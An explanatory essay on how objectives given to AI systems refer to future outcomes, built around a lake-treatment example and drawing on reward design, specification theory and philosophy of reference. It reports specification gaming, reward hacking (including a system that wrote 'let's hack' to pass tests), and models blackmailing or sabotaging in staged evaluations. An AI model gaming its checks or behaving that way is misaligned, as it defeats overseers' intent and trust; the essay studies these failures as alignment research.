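# How AI objectives refer to outcomes that do not yet exist, and how far that reference can be checked in advance

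## What an objective says and what would satisfy it

In artificial intelligence, an objective is whatever a person gives a system to bring about. It may be an English sentence, a formula, program code, or a scoring model trained on examples. Objectives nearly always concern the future, so the person who sets one has to pick out a state of the world that does not exist yet. Philosophers use the word "reference" for the relation between an expression and what it picks out. If an objective refers to the wrong state, a capable system can do exactly what the objective requires and still produce a result that the person who set it did not intend.

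In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel (2020) quotes the line in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* when he asks what AI systems ought to aim at. Wiener's advice assumes that people can be sure beforehand, but it is not obvious how they could be when the purpose is a future state.

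### An objective for a lake

Suppose an AI system runs the water treatment for a town lake. It controls the aerators, the dosing pumps and the sluice on the stream that feeds the lake. In January, the lake's manager types in the objective "On 1 July the lake is safe to swim in."

In January the lake exists, but the state she has named does not exist yet. Nobody can yet sample the lake's 1 July water or swim in it.

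People could still argue about the sentence's satisfaction condition, which is what would have to be true for the objective to count as achieved. A lake full of sewage clearly fails, but it is less clear whether "safe" covers a toddler who swallows a mouthful or only a healthy adult, and whether "the lake" means all of it or only the roped-off part by the beach. Water with enough disinfectant to kill every microbe and most of the fish might be safe to swim in, and the sentence doesn't mention fish. It also doesn't specify whether the lake must still be safe on 2 July. Each answer the manager gave to such questions would change which outcomes count as a success. She can settle the satisfaction condition in January, but she can't check whether the lake meets it until July.

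A forecaster could have written the same ten words as a prediction, but as an objective they set a target that the lake has to reach. The sentence can also be used as a specification, a statement that serves as the standard for a system or an outcome. An inspector uses it this way if she judges the lake by it on 1 July.

The meaning of "specification" varies a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it as a specific definition of desired system *behaviour*. That fits a rule about actions, such as "never open the sluice at night", better than a sentence about water in July. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the term much more broadly, to include the environment in which a system learns and the algorithm that trains it.

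### From the sentence to a number

A system built on a language model can use the manager's sentence as written, but a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, needs a number to increase. Gabriel, following the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, lists four parts of such a system, and each has a counterpart at the lake.

The policy is the rule that determines what the system does in each situation, such as shutting the sluice and doubling the air when the stream is in flood and the water is warm. The reward function assigns a number to states, actions or observations, and the system's task is to maximize the total. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come, which matters because opening the sluice on 20 June may not reduce the reward that day but may reduce it a great deal by 1 July. The last part is a model of the environment, or world model, which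 predicts the effects of the system's actions, for instance how many bacteria the lake will hold ten days after a given dose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, calls for a mathematical world model and a separate mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.

For the reward function somebody has to find a thing to measure. Say that a sensor under the bathing platform reports bacteria per 100 ml once an hour, and that the engineer picks 200 as the limit. (The figure is invented, for illustration only; it is not a health standard.) Write $b_t$ for the reading in hour $t$ of 1 July. The reward for that hour is

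$$r_t = 1 \text{ if } b_t < 200, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

and the total is $R = \sum_{t=1}^{24} r_t$. The best possible score is 24.

This $R$ is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome somebody wants. A score of 24 means that one instrument gave 24 low readings. Even if those readings are accurate, they do not show that the lake is safe to swim in, because $R$ leaves out hazards such as toxins from algae.

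*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) says that the usual design of machine learning algorithms forces people to write a simplified proxy for the goal they have in mind, and that good proxies get harder to find as the task gets more complex. It adds that much of the field's progress came on tasks where a good-enough proxy was easy to find. "Make the fewest errors on this set of labelled pictures" is a decent proxy for "classify any picture correctly". Amazon used a worse proxy when it built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. Resemblance to past hires stood in for being a strong candidate, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained words like "women's".

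A proxy can also fail because it counts the wrong kind of thing. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The objective should have been a clean floor. In the same way, a reward for bacteria *removed* from the lake would give the system an incentive to let sewage in first.

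Gabriel warns that a nearly correct proxy may not give a nearly correct result, since the best state according to the proxy can be disastrous according to the true objective. Maximising a score favours extreme cases, where a small difference between proxy and outcome can become a large one.

### Four questions about one system

When people ask what an AI system is "really trying to do", they often run together four questions that have separate answers:

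- What does the author want?
- What does the objective say?
- What does the trained system pursue?
- What happens?

One July, the system could pour in disinfectant until the sensor reads 3. It would score 24 out of 24, but dead fish would line the shore and the town would close the beach because of the smell. This outcome would satisfy the objective as worded but not the manager's wishes. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, behaviour that meets the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known case from that period is an agent that engineers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. More capable systems still have this problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a system looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming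 work, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. They describe this kind of loophole-finding as a leading concern among people who build evaluations.

Now suppose the objective is correct but the training is flawed. The engineers trained the system on simulated summers in which all the dirt came down the northern stream, so it learned to keep the northern sluice shut. When a storm in the real July washes filth in from the south, the system still competently guards the north. Google DeepMind (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and stresses that it can occur even when the specification is correct. In CoinRun, another video game, an agent learned to collect a coin that lay at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both game-playing agents are small, and it is uncertain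 whether terms like "goal" even apply to large current models. According to Bengio and colleagues, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, frontier systems have, so most alignment research works on behaviour.

Finally, even if the wording and the training are both good, a farmer's slurry tank can burst on 30 June and pollute the lake. Conversely, after a dry spring the lake may be lovely on 1 July even though the objective was badly written and the system did almost nothing. So a good outcome is weak evidence that the author chose her objective well.

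This report is about reference, which belongs to the step from what the author wants to what the objective says. A failure in training or a burst tank can ruin the result in July as thoroughly as an error in that step, but rewording the objective in January would not have prevented either.

"What the author wants" could mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, expressed intentions, preferences, interests and values, and an AI system could follow any one of these and go against the others. For questions of reference, the relevant one is the intention, what the manager meant by her words. She may have meant something foolish, which Gabriel gives as a reason to limit how far a system should follow intentions, but a foolish objective can still refer to a definite outcome. She may also have meant nothing definite. Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how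 to define a person's true goals when her preferences are incomplete or still changing. If the manager has never thought about toddlers, she has no intention about them for the wording to capture until she makes up her mind.

An established set of terms makes some of the same distinctions, dividing specifications into ideal, design and revealed. *Alignment of Language Agents* takes the contrast between ideal and design from work by Ortega and Maini in 2018. Rudner and Toner explain the terms with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description that matches the designer's wishes completely, in which the mug reaches its destination in reasonable time and nothing breaks, including the mug. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement.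 The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use.

At the lake, the formula $R$ is the design specification, and the manager's sentence falls somewhere between it and the ideal specification. If the system takes English directly, the sentence is itself the design specification. Reference can therefore go wrong twice, once when she puts her wish into words and again when an engineer turns the words into a formula. The revealed specification fits the four questions less neatly. Rudner and Toner use the term for observed behaviour, while other writers use it for the objective that an observer could infer from that behaviour. At the lake, anyone can see the sluice movements, but "it is guarding the north" is a hypothesis about them.

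### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification is what its author wants. The difference matters a great deal when the outcome lies in the future. Russell and colleagues phrase the two questions as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?"

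NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as proof that a product meets each of its "shall" statements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Suppose the lake's specification includes the line "the system shall never release more than 5 kg of disinfectant in a day". In January an engineer already has both this requirement and the code of the limiter on the dosing pump. She can read the code, prove that no path through it exceeds 5 kg, and then run it against ten years of recorded weather.

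A more ambitious verification would cover the lake as well as the pump. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a result as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. Here $\phi$ might be "the stream never carries more than a set amount of sewage in a day" and $\psi$ "every reading on 1 July is below 200". Even if the theorem is correct, the outcome in July could still be bad, because a storm makes $\phi$ false or because $\psi$ holds and people hate the result. Bengio and colleagues report that methods for quantitative guarantees are not yet practical for frontier systems, but an engineer who fails to prove $\psi$ still knows what she was trying to prove.

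For validation, suppose the manager shows $R$ to the town's health officer, who points out that a bloom of toxic algae could make swimmers ill while the bacteria count stayed at 40. She has found a fault in the specification that work on the pump code would not have revealed. This is also an advance check, a test of what the objective refers to, made before deployment.

Russell and colleagues say that a proof could not replace the officer's judgement. It is not possible to verify the specification, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to verify it against. Any such definition would be a further specification that somebody would have to validate. Programmers have the same problem. *Intent Formalization* (2026), on getting AI systems to write reliable code, states that only the user, whose intent exists only in her head, can judge whether a specification is correct.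 *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with people who prove programs correct for a living. One said that after a successful proof the work is not quite over, since one still has to know that the specification is good. Some of them review specifications by hand, which is error-prone, and another complained that "specifications are harder to understand than the code".

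Still, a programmer who doubts her specification can often run the program and look at the output. Validation usually works in a similar way. NASA has engineers compare a system's products at every level with what the stakeholders expect, ending with the finished, integrated product. The lake controller may well be finished in January, but the town cares about the water in July, and nobody can show the swimmers a sample of that water yet. The manager can only compare her words with her own idea of July, which probably has the same gaps as the words.

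She does have two real examples, last July and the lake in the next valley, and she should use them. Looking through last summer's complaints might well have turned up the algae. The examples help much less with the fish, because last July no system was working on the lake to get a low reading out of one sensor, so the records contain nothing like a lake with a reading of 3 and no fish. A check in January can catch that case only if somebody thinks of it first.

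## Descriptions and specifications with the same content

The manager's ten words about the lake can serve as a forecast or an objective, depending only on how people use them. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". It affects checking because forecasts and objectives can go wrong in different ways.

### A shopping list and a detective's record

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in section 32 of her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists could match item for item. If both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his record, and he should correct it by changing the word to "margarine". Making the same change to the shopping list would not correct the man's mistake, because that mistake is in what he did.

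The detective's record is meant to match the world, so a mismatch is a mistake in the record. This is called word-to-world fit. The wife's list has world-to-word fit, because someone is meant to make the world match the list, and if it doesn't match, the mistake is in what that person did.

John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) uses this contrast to classify speech acts. Statements and predictions have word-to-world fit, while orders and promises have world-to-word fit. "I'm glad I married you" has neither, since the speaker assumes the marriage took place. "I declare you man and wife" has both, since saying it in the right setting marries the couple. Declarations can't bring about every kind of outcome. A health officer can open a beach by declaring it open, but she can't clean the water that way. An objective for an AI system belongs with the orders, because stating it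 doesn't bring about the outcome it describes.

Writers label directions of fit inconsistently. Some call the fit of a belief "mind-to-world", because the mind has to match the world, while others call it "world-to-mind", because the world shapes the belief. J. L. Austin, who introduced the phrase "direction of fit" in 1953, was drawing a different distinction, between fitting a name to an item and fitting an item to a name. It is safer to ask whether the fault would lie in the words or in the world if the two disagreed.

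### One definition of the greatest common divisor

The same contrast turns up when the "words" are a formula. The computer scientist Raymond Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, starts from the usual definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers $x$ and $y$:

$$\mathrm{Gcd}(x,y,z) := D(z,x)\wedge D(z,y)\wedge \forall w\,\big((D(w,x)\wedge D(w,y))\to w\le z\big)$$

Here $D(z,x)$ means that $z$ divides $x$, so the formula requires $z$ to divide both numbers and no common divisor to be larger. For 18 and 12, only $z = 6$ satisfies the formula.

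So far this is mathematics, and it makes no demand on any program. That changes when somebody takes a particular program and decides that the definition is to govern it. Turner's program is Euclid's method, which keeps taking remainders until it reaches zero. Given 18 and 12 it finds the remainder 6, then divides 12 by 6, finds the remainder 0, and prints 6. Write $P(x,y,z)$ for "given $x$ and $y$, the program outputs $z$". The program is correct if

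$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall z:\; P(x,y,z)\to \mathrm{Gcd}(x,y,z).$$

(A program that never prints anything also passes, so a working engineer would add that it has to finish.)

Somebody could prove that the program, as a mathematical object, meets this condition, but more often people run it. The condition then applies to a physical device, so only an experiment can show whether it is met, and the experiment tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware along with the program. The definition is still the standard in both cases.

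Turner then changes the story so that someone who doesn't know the programming language finds the program on a piece of paper and wonders what it does. She tracks down an implementation, tries some inputs, and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. Her guess is the same formula as before, linked to the device by the same condition, but the formula is now a theory of the program.

Suppose the device prints 3 for 18 and 12. An engineer who holds the definition as a specification will conclude that something is broken and fix the program. The person with the scrap of paper will conclude that her guess was wrong and leave the program alone, perhaps trying "the greatest *odd* common divisor" next. The only difference is whether the program or the definition gets changed. Turner calls this governance, and he locates it in a person's act of either giving the definition authority over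 the program or taking the program as given. Reading the formula will not show which of these the person has done.

People can also change whether they treat a text as a description or a specification, and in software projects they do so routinely. Turner says that developers start by building a theory of what their clients want. They hold interviews and focus groups, and revise the theory if it gets the clients wrong. Eventually the theory settles and everyone agrees to build to it. Turner calls this the intentional shift and, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says that an empirical proposition has "hardened into a rule".

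After talking to the manager, the engineer might decide that she wants a bacteria reading below 200 throughout 1 July. In January this is a claim about the manager, and it can be false. If the health officer brings up toxic algae and the manager says she obviously doesn't want those either, the engineer learns that his claim was false and corrects it. But if nobody mentions algae before they sign the document on 1 February, a simulated July with a reading of 40 and a lake full of algae passes. Signing doesn't change the formula, but an objection that would have been a correction the day before is now a change request.

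Turner admits that this is an idealisation and that developers may switch between the two attitudes throughout the work, but problems start when they stop switching.

### Reward models go through the same shift

A reward model is a reward function that engineers learn from judgements instead of writing by hand. In the common method, people see two answers $a$ and $b$ and choose the better one. The engineers then fit a score $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring $a$ comes out as

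$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

If $a$ scores 2 points more than $b$, the formula predicts that about 88% of people will prefer $a$. If only half of them do, the prediction is wrong and the next training step changes $r$. At this stage the reward model is a fallible description of human judgement.

Then the engineers freeze $r$ and train another system to produce answers that score well. The reward model is now the standard for judging answers, so a low score counts against the answer, and training changes the system that produced it.

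Engineers can detect different errors at the two stages. While fitting the scores, they can find disagreements between the model and judgements people have made, including those kept back for testing, but not disagreements about answers nobody has judged. Once the scores are the standard, engineers can find answers that score poorly, but an answer that the reward model overrates looks like a success, and training favours such answers. To detect one, somebody has to ask people to judge high-scoring answers, which means treating $r$ as a description again.

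*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers were trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that a language-model judge had found free of misbehaviour, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they then selected responses by the score of the company's preference model, a reward model of the kind just described, the result was even worse. They suspect that the preference model was badly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in such situations. They had to test the trained model separately to discover the problem, because the scores could not have revealed it.

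### Sentences that describe a model in order to change it

Some developers also publish long documents in plain English about how their models are to behave. Much of OpenAI's Model Spec takes the form "the assistant should …", so its direction of fit is easy to see. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026 edition) is harder to classify. Its overview begins with "Claude is trained by Anthropic", which is a true statement.

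Other sentences describe Claude in human terms. Anthropic says it does this because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts anyway, after training on so much human text, and because it thinks encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. The first reason is a prediction about the model and the second is an aim for it, and a single sentence about Claude's character can serve as both.

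The grammar is odder still in the training documents that developers generate from such a text. Kutasov and colleagues compared several framings, among them "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X", "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X" and "Claude has a preference to do X". The first is worded as a report about a company and the other two as reports about a model, but all three go into the training data to make the model become like X. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a set of 2,500 documents meant to give a model compassion for other beings. The design rules forbid all moral imperatives, such as "you should care about animals". The documents are instead written on the assumption that a model that training has made helpful, harmless and honest will come to feel for non-human beings of its own accord.

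One text can go through Turner's shift within a single training pipeline. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the model first trains on documents that describe a constitution's rules in various settings. Later, a second model checks each of its answers against the same constitution and sets the reward.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that some representations describe and direct at the same time. Her example is the dance a honeybee uses to direct its nestmates to nectar. She thinks the dance gives the other bees a single inner state that both represents where the nectar is and guides their flight, so there is no need to credit them with a belief about the nectar, a desire for it and an inference from the two. Similarly, saying "In this house we take our shoes off" to a visiting child both describes what the household does and tells the child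 what to do.

This doesn't really break the distinction, because the two kinds of fault stay separate. If there is no nectar at the spot, the dance was wrong, whereas if a bee flies the other way, the fault is in its flight. Likewise, if a model trained on "Claude does not blackmail people" blackmails someone, a reporter who relied on the sentence has learned that it is false, while the trainer has learned that the model needs more work. Millikan's cases do, however, rule out sorting sentences into descriptions and specifications by their grammar.

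### Whether such descriptions change behaviour

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by going against the intent of a request. They generated two sets of documents, one describing a fictional setting in which Claude often reward hacks and the other a setting in which it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. Reward hacking did not increase in another model of the same series trained on the first set, and the researchers don't know why. Realistic later training removed the worst effects and weakened the others. The researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

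In a side result, Hu and colleagues found that the documents about the well-behaved Claude cut reward hacking but raised the share of responses in which the model reasoned about getting reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%. They traced the increase to documents that gave maximising reward as a reason for following the user's intent. The model picked up this reason as well as the intended conclusion.

The first controlled study of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, came a year later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They wrote 4,174 questions that each give an AI in a difficult situation a choice between a good and a bad action. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated thousands of stories, articles and papers in which an AI in a similar situation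 does either the right thing or the wrong thing. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

After identical further training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first and last rows still differed, at 34% and 9%. The added good examples accounted for most of the difference. The result has made "self-fulfilling misalignment" a familiar phrase for the idea that models turn out badly because they have read so much about AI turning out badly. The filtering row gives that idea some support, but the added bad examples had little effect, and after the further training that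 model did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. The experiment also used a small model answering two-option questions, with one training run per condition.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a bigger model, about the size of o4-mini. One version of the model read 230,000 of the good documents and another read 230,000 of the bad ones during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the training that teaches step-by-step reasoning. On the two-option questions, the good documents helped and the bad ones hurt, though less than before. On more realistic chat tests, the two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model that had read neither set. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the topic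 of misalignment more prominent to the model. If so, they were not working as descriptions, since it made little difference which description the model read.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a different kind of document. They trained on text about Claude's constitution together with fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably, and the rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Their documents focus on principles and character, while OpenAI's described single incidents. That might explain the different results, but the models, the later training and the tests also differed. A related method trains the model on documents about its specification just before fine-tuning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on how the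 earlier documents explained the behaviour. According to Anthropic, training on 41 million tokens (word pieces) of such documents before fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour more than fine-tuning alone did, at every amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly such descriptions hold. They invented a world of trading ships in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages, either by following a Charter with rules of fair allocation or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the Charter, then on 8,192 worked assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest, so that the examples didn't favour either motive. When the Charter's choice was no longer the cheapest, the model followed the Charter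 90% of the time.

Then they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chooses the cheap crew, contrary to the Charter. The figure dropped to 13%.

In conversation, the two versions of the model were hard to tell apart. Both could recite the Charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit. In another experiment, with reinforcement learning and visible reasoning, a model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter word for word but still picked the cheap crew. The models partly learned rules that appeared in the documents but never in the worked assignments. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described a rule without showing anyone applying it. These results come from an artificial setting, mostly with one run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect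 that the big companies have better training methods.

Still, the documents' effect on behaviour in these experiments, which was sometimes large, doesn't make them the standard for judging that behaviour. A model can describe the Charter accurately and still break it. Baines and colleagues count the broken rule as a failure of the model because they were using the Charter as a specification. An anthropologist using it to describe how AI clerks behave would have corrected the document instead.

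### Reading a written reward as evidence

So a developer can use a description as an instruction. A system can also interpret an instruction as a description of what its author had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this approach for reward functions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for a world with dirt paths and lawns, and it works well there. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function therefore has no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises the function as written drives into the lava. They propose that the robot treat the written reward as an observation about the intended one, made in the setting Alice had in mind.

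They describe a route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and suppose that a reward is a weighted sum of these. Call the weights Alice wrote $\tilde w$, the weights she really wants $w^*$, and the world she designed for $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes that a robot with the written reward would take in $\tilde M$. The key assumption is that Alice is a decent designer, so that she tends to write rewards which lead to good behaviour in $\tilde M$ by her true standard:

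$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the posterior, the probability that the true weights are $w$ given what she wrote:

$$P(w^*=w\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int \exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi_v)\,dv,$$

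where $v$ runs over all the rewards she could have written and $\tilde\phi_v$ are the features that each would have led to.

There is no lava in $\tilde M$, so the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice might have written. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and everywhere inside $\tilde Z$, so it drops out of both. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, so Alice's reward function carries *no information* about lava. Reading the function literally means treating her silence as a weight of zero, which attributes to her a definite opinion she never had.

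Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each step lowers a route's score by 0.1. The straight route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes 9 steps and avoids it. Three weights for lava drawn from the posterior might be −2, 0 and +2. Their average is 0, so a robot that uses the average scores the straight route at −0.5 and the detour at −0.9, and drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the sampled weights. The straight route then scores −2.5, so the robot takes the detour.

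"Inverse Reward Design" tests this in small grid worlds, with no lava in the design world and 5% lava in the test world, and counts the runs in which the robot touched lava. The method led to far fewer such runs than the literal reading. It did about as well when the robot had no lava detector and got only raw numbers from its sensors. When the reward depended on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier labeled some lava squares as target.

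Inverse reward design is clever but has obvious drawbacks. A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The computation requires solving a full planning problem many times. The true reward must also be among the candidates, or at least close to one, which is a demanding assumption when the candidates are weighted sums. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, has the system choose informative sets of reward functions for the designer to compare. In their tests, this substantially outperformed the original method. These methods have not put an end to literal readings, as the "let's hack" case of 2025 shows.

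In the lake example, this approach can avoid a harm that nobody thought of in advance, which looked impossible in January. The fish were alive in every summer the engineer had on record, so his formula carries no information about dead fish, just as Alice's carries none about lava. A cautious controller would therefore hold back from a dose that kills them. But the controller's data must include the fish in some form. If it receives only a bacteria count, there is no weight on fish for it to be uncertain about.

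### Objections to the two directions

Philosophers have attacked direction of fit mostly as an account of belief and desire. In 1987, Michael Smith proposed defining the two by how they behave. A belief that p tends to disappear when its holder perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to persist and move its holder to make p true. In *Against Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire* (2001), David Sobel and David Copp replied that beliefs and desires don't reliably behave this way. Some beliefs persist whatever the evidence against them, and a fair-weather fan stops wanting his team to win once it starts losing.

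People sometimes revise specifications to fit the facts, too. A council that finds 300 bacteria where the limit is 200, and then raises the limit to 400, is treating its standard the way a forecaster treats a bad forecast. So what people *tend* to revise can't fully distinguish specifications from descriptions. Lloyd Humberstone's *Direction of Fit* (1992) looks instead at a person's background intentions. Someone who believes p intends not to go on believing it if p is false, whether or not she succeeds. This is close to Turner's idea that a person makes something a standard by taking it as one. Sobel and Copp's objection is therefore strongest where no such act can be identified, for instance when researchers try to tell a trained model's goals from its beliefs by seeing which of them change under pressure.

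*On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit* (2014) raises a more basic objection. Kim Frost argues that the two directions are not one relation read forwards and backwards, because the way a belief aims at truth isn't the mirror image of the way a desire aims at its fulfilment. Anscombe's shopping example already hints at this asymmetry. If the detective's record doesn't match the shopping, the record is wrong, but the shopping can fail to match the wife's list without anyone having done anything wrong, for example because the shops had run out of butter. The farmer's burst slurry tank is also a failure of this sort. Anscombe spoke only of cases where the mismatch is itself the mistake.

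Frost may well be right about the mind, but checking an objective requires only that the people involved know, for a given formula at a given time, whether they will change the formula or the thing it represents if the two don't match. They can know this even if "direction of fit" names nothing unified.

### What can count against a specification

If the sensor reads 900 on 1 July, the forecaster who predicted a safe lake was wrong, but the specification was not, because it contains no claim that the reading would be low. The lake with a reading of 3 and dead fish on the shore satisfies the specification, so it doesn't refute it either. No state of the lake, taken alone, can refute the specification, so validation needs a second standard, and the only candidate is what the author meant.

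To validate the formula, somebody has to stop treating it as a specification and read it again as a theory about the manager, not the lake. The dead fish are then a counterexample to it, because the formula gives that lake the highest possible score and the manager would hate it.

An engineer can partly check the formula in January, because the manager and at least some of her wishes already exist, even though the July water doesn't. He can describe the lake with the dead fish to her and ask whether she would want it. If she says no, he has found an error in the formula five months early. But she may answer differently in July, and he has to explain the case to her without a real lake to show her.

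## How words pick out things that do not exist yet

The easiest way to show somebody what a word stands for is to point. The manager can point at her lake but not at the water that will be in it next July, and nobody can point at a child who will be born next year. An objective about such things has to pick them out some other way. Philosophers disagree about whether words can pick out a *particular* future thing or can only specify what kind of thing it has to be.

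### Descriptions and names

Ryle argued in *Dilemmas* (1954) that statements about what will happen can only be general. Before 1815, someone could have made up a story about a battle at Waterloo, in as much detail as he liked, and the story might have come true. But he couldn't have used "the Battle of Waterloo" as a name, because it was still an open question whether there would be a battle. Similarly, when Ryle predicts the next eclipse of the moon, he can make statements about the moon but not yet about the eclipse.

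On this view, "the lake" in the manager's objective refers to a particular thing, and the rest is a condition. Any July that meets the condition satisfies the objective, perhaps including the one with the dead fish, because she hasn't singled out one future state of the lake.

Objectives about prevention show the same thing more clearly. Ryle imagines a city engineer who has replaced a dangerous crossroads with a roundabout. The engineer can say that certain kinds of accident have become rare, but he can't list the accidents he averted, because they never happened. Similarly, someone inspecting a system told to prevent drownings could compare this summer's number of drownings with last summer's, but would have no prevented drowning to examine.

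Arthur Prior defended a similar view in "Identifiable Individuals" (1960), using a story that Adams (1986) quotes in *Time and Thisness*. Long before Caesar and Antony, a prophet foretells a man called "Caesar" who will be murdered and a man called "Antony" who will dally with Cleopatra. The prophet then wonders whether it will be the other way round, so that the man he mentioned second will be the one called "Caesar" and murdered. Prior thought this changed nothing. Even after both men had lived and died, it would be senseless to ask which of the two prophecies had come true, because the prophet had only two descriptions, and neither man existed yet for him to refer to.

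David Kaplan's best-known example supports the opposite view. He gives the name "Newman 1" to the first human being born in the twenty-first century. If exactly one person fits that description, the name refers to that person, even when we consider how things might have gone differently. It can't turn out that Newman 1 was born in the twentieth century, although Newman 1 could have been, since a birth five minutes earlier might have been enough. As Adams points out, this gives Kaplan's side an answer to Prior. If the prophet's phrase "the second man" refers to whoever fits the second description, then it is senseless to wonder whether that man will fit the first.

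Keith Donnellan accepted that the name would refer to somebody but doubted that it let anyone know anything about that person before the birth. Suppose the child turns out to be called John, and one of the philosophers meets him as an adult. Donnellan thought it would be outrageous to tell him, "I knew twenty-five years before your birth that you would be the first child of the century." He suggested that beliefs can be about a person only if that person played some part in how others came to hold them, which an unborn child can't do. Adams agrees that the remark would be false but shows that Kaplan's side can also explain why. People knew that Hesperus was Hesperus without knowing that Hesperus was Phosphorus, although both are names for Venus. Similarly, the philosophers might have known something about John under the name "Newman 1" but not under the name "John".

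The real Newman 1 is now about twenty-five, and nobody knows who it is. This is mostly because we lack the records, but also because the stipulation doesn't specify a clock. Midnight reaches Kiribati many hours before London, so the first baby of the century by Kiribati's clocks was born on 31 December by London's. Until somebody chooses a clock, "Newman 1" is *indeterminate* between at least two babies, which means that no fact, known or unknown, makes it refer to one and not the other. Once somebody chooses, the name refers to a definite person, even if nobody can identify them. More records would help identify that person, but they wouldn't settle which clock to use. The difference matters for checking an objective, because investigation can find what the objective refers to only if that is already settled.

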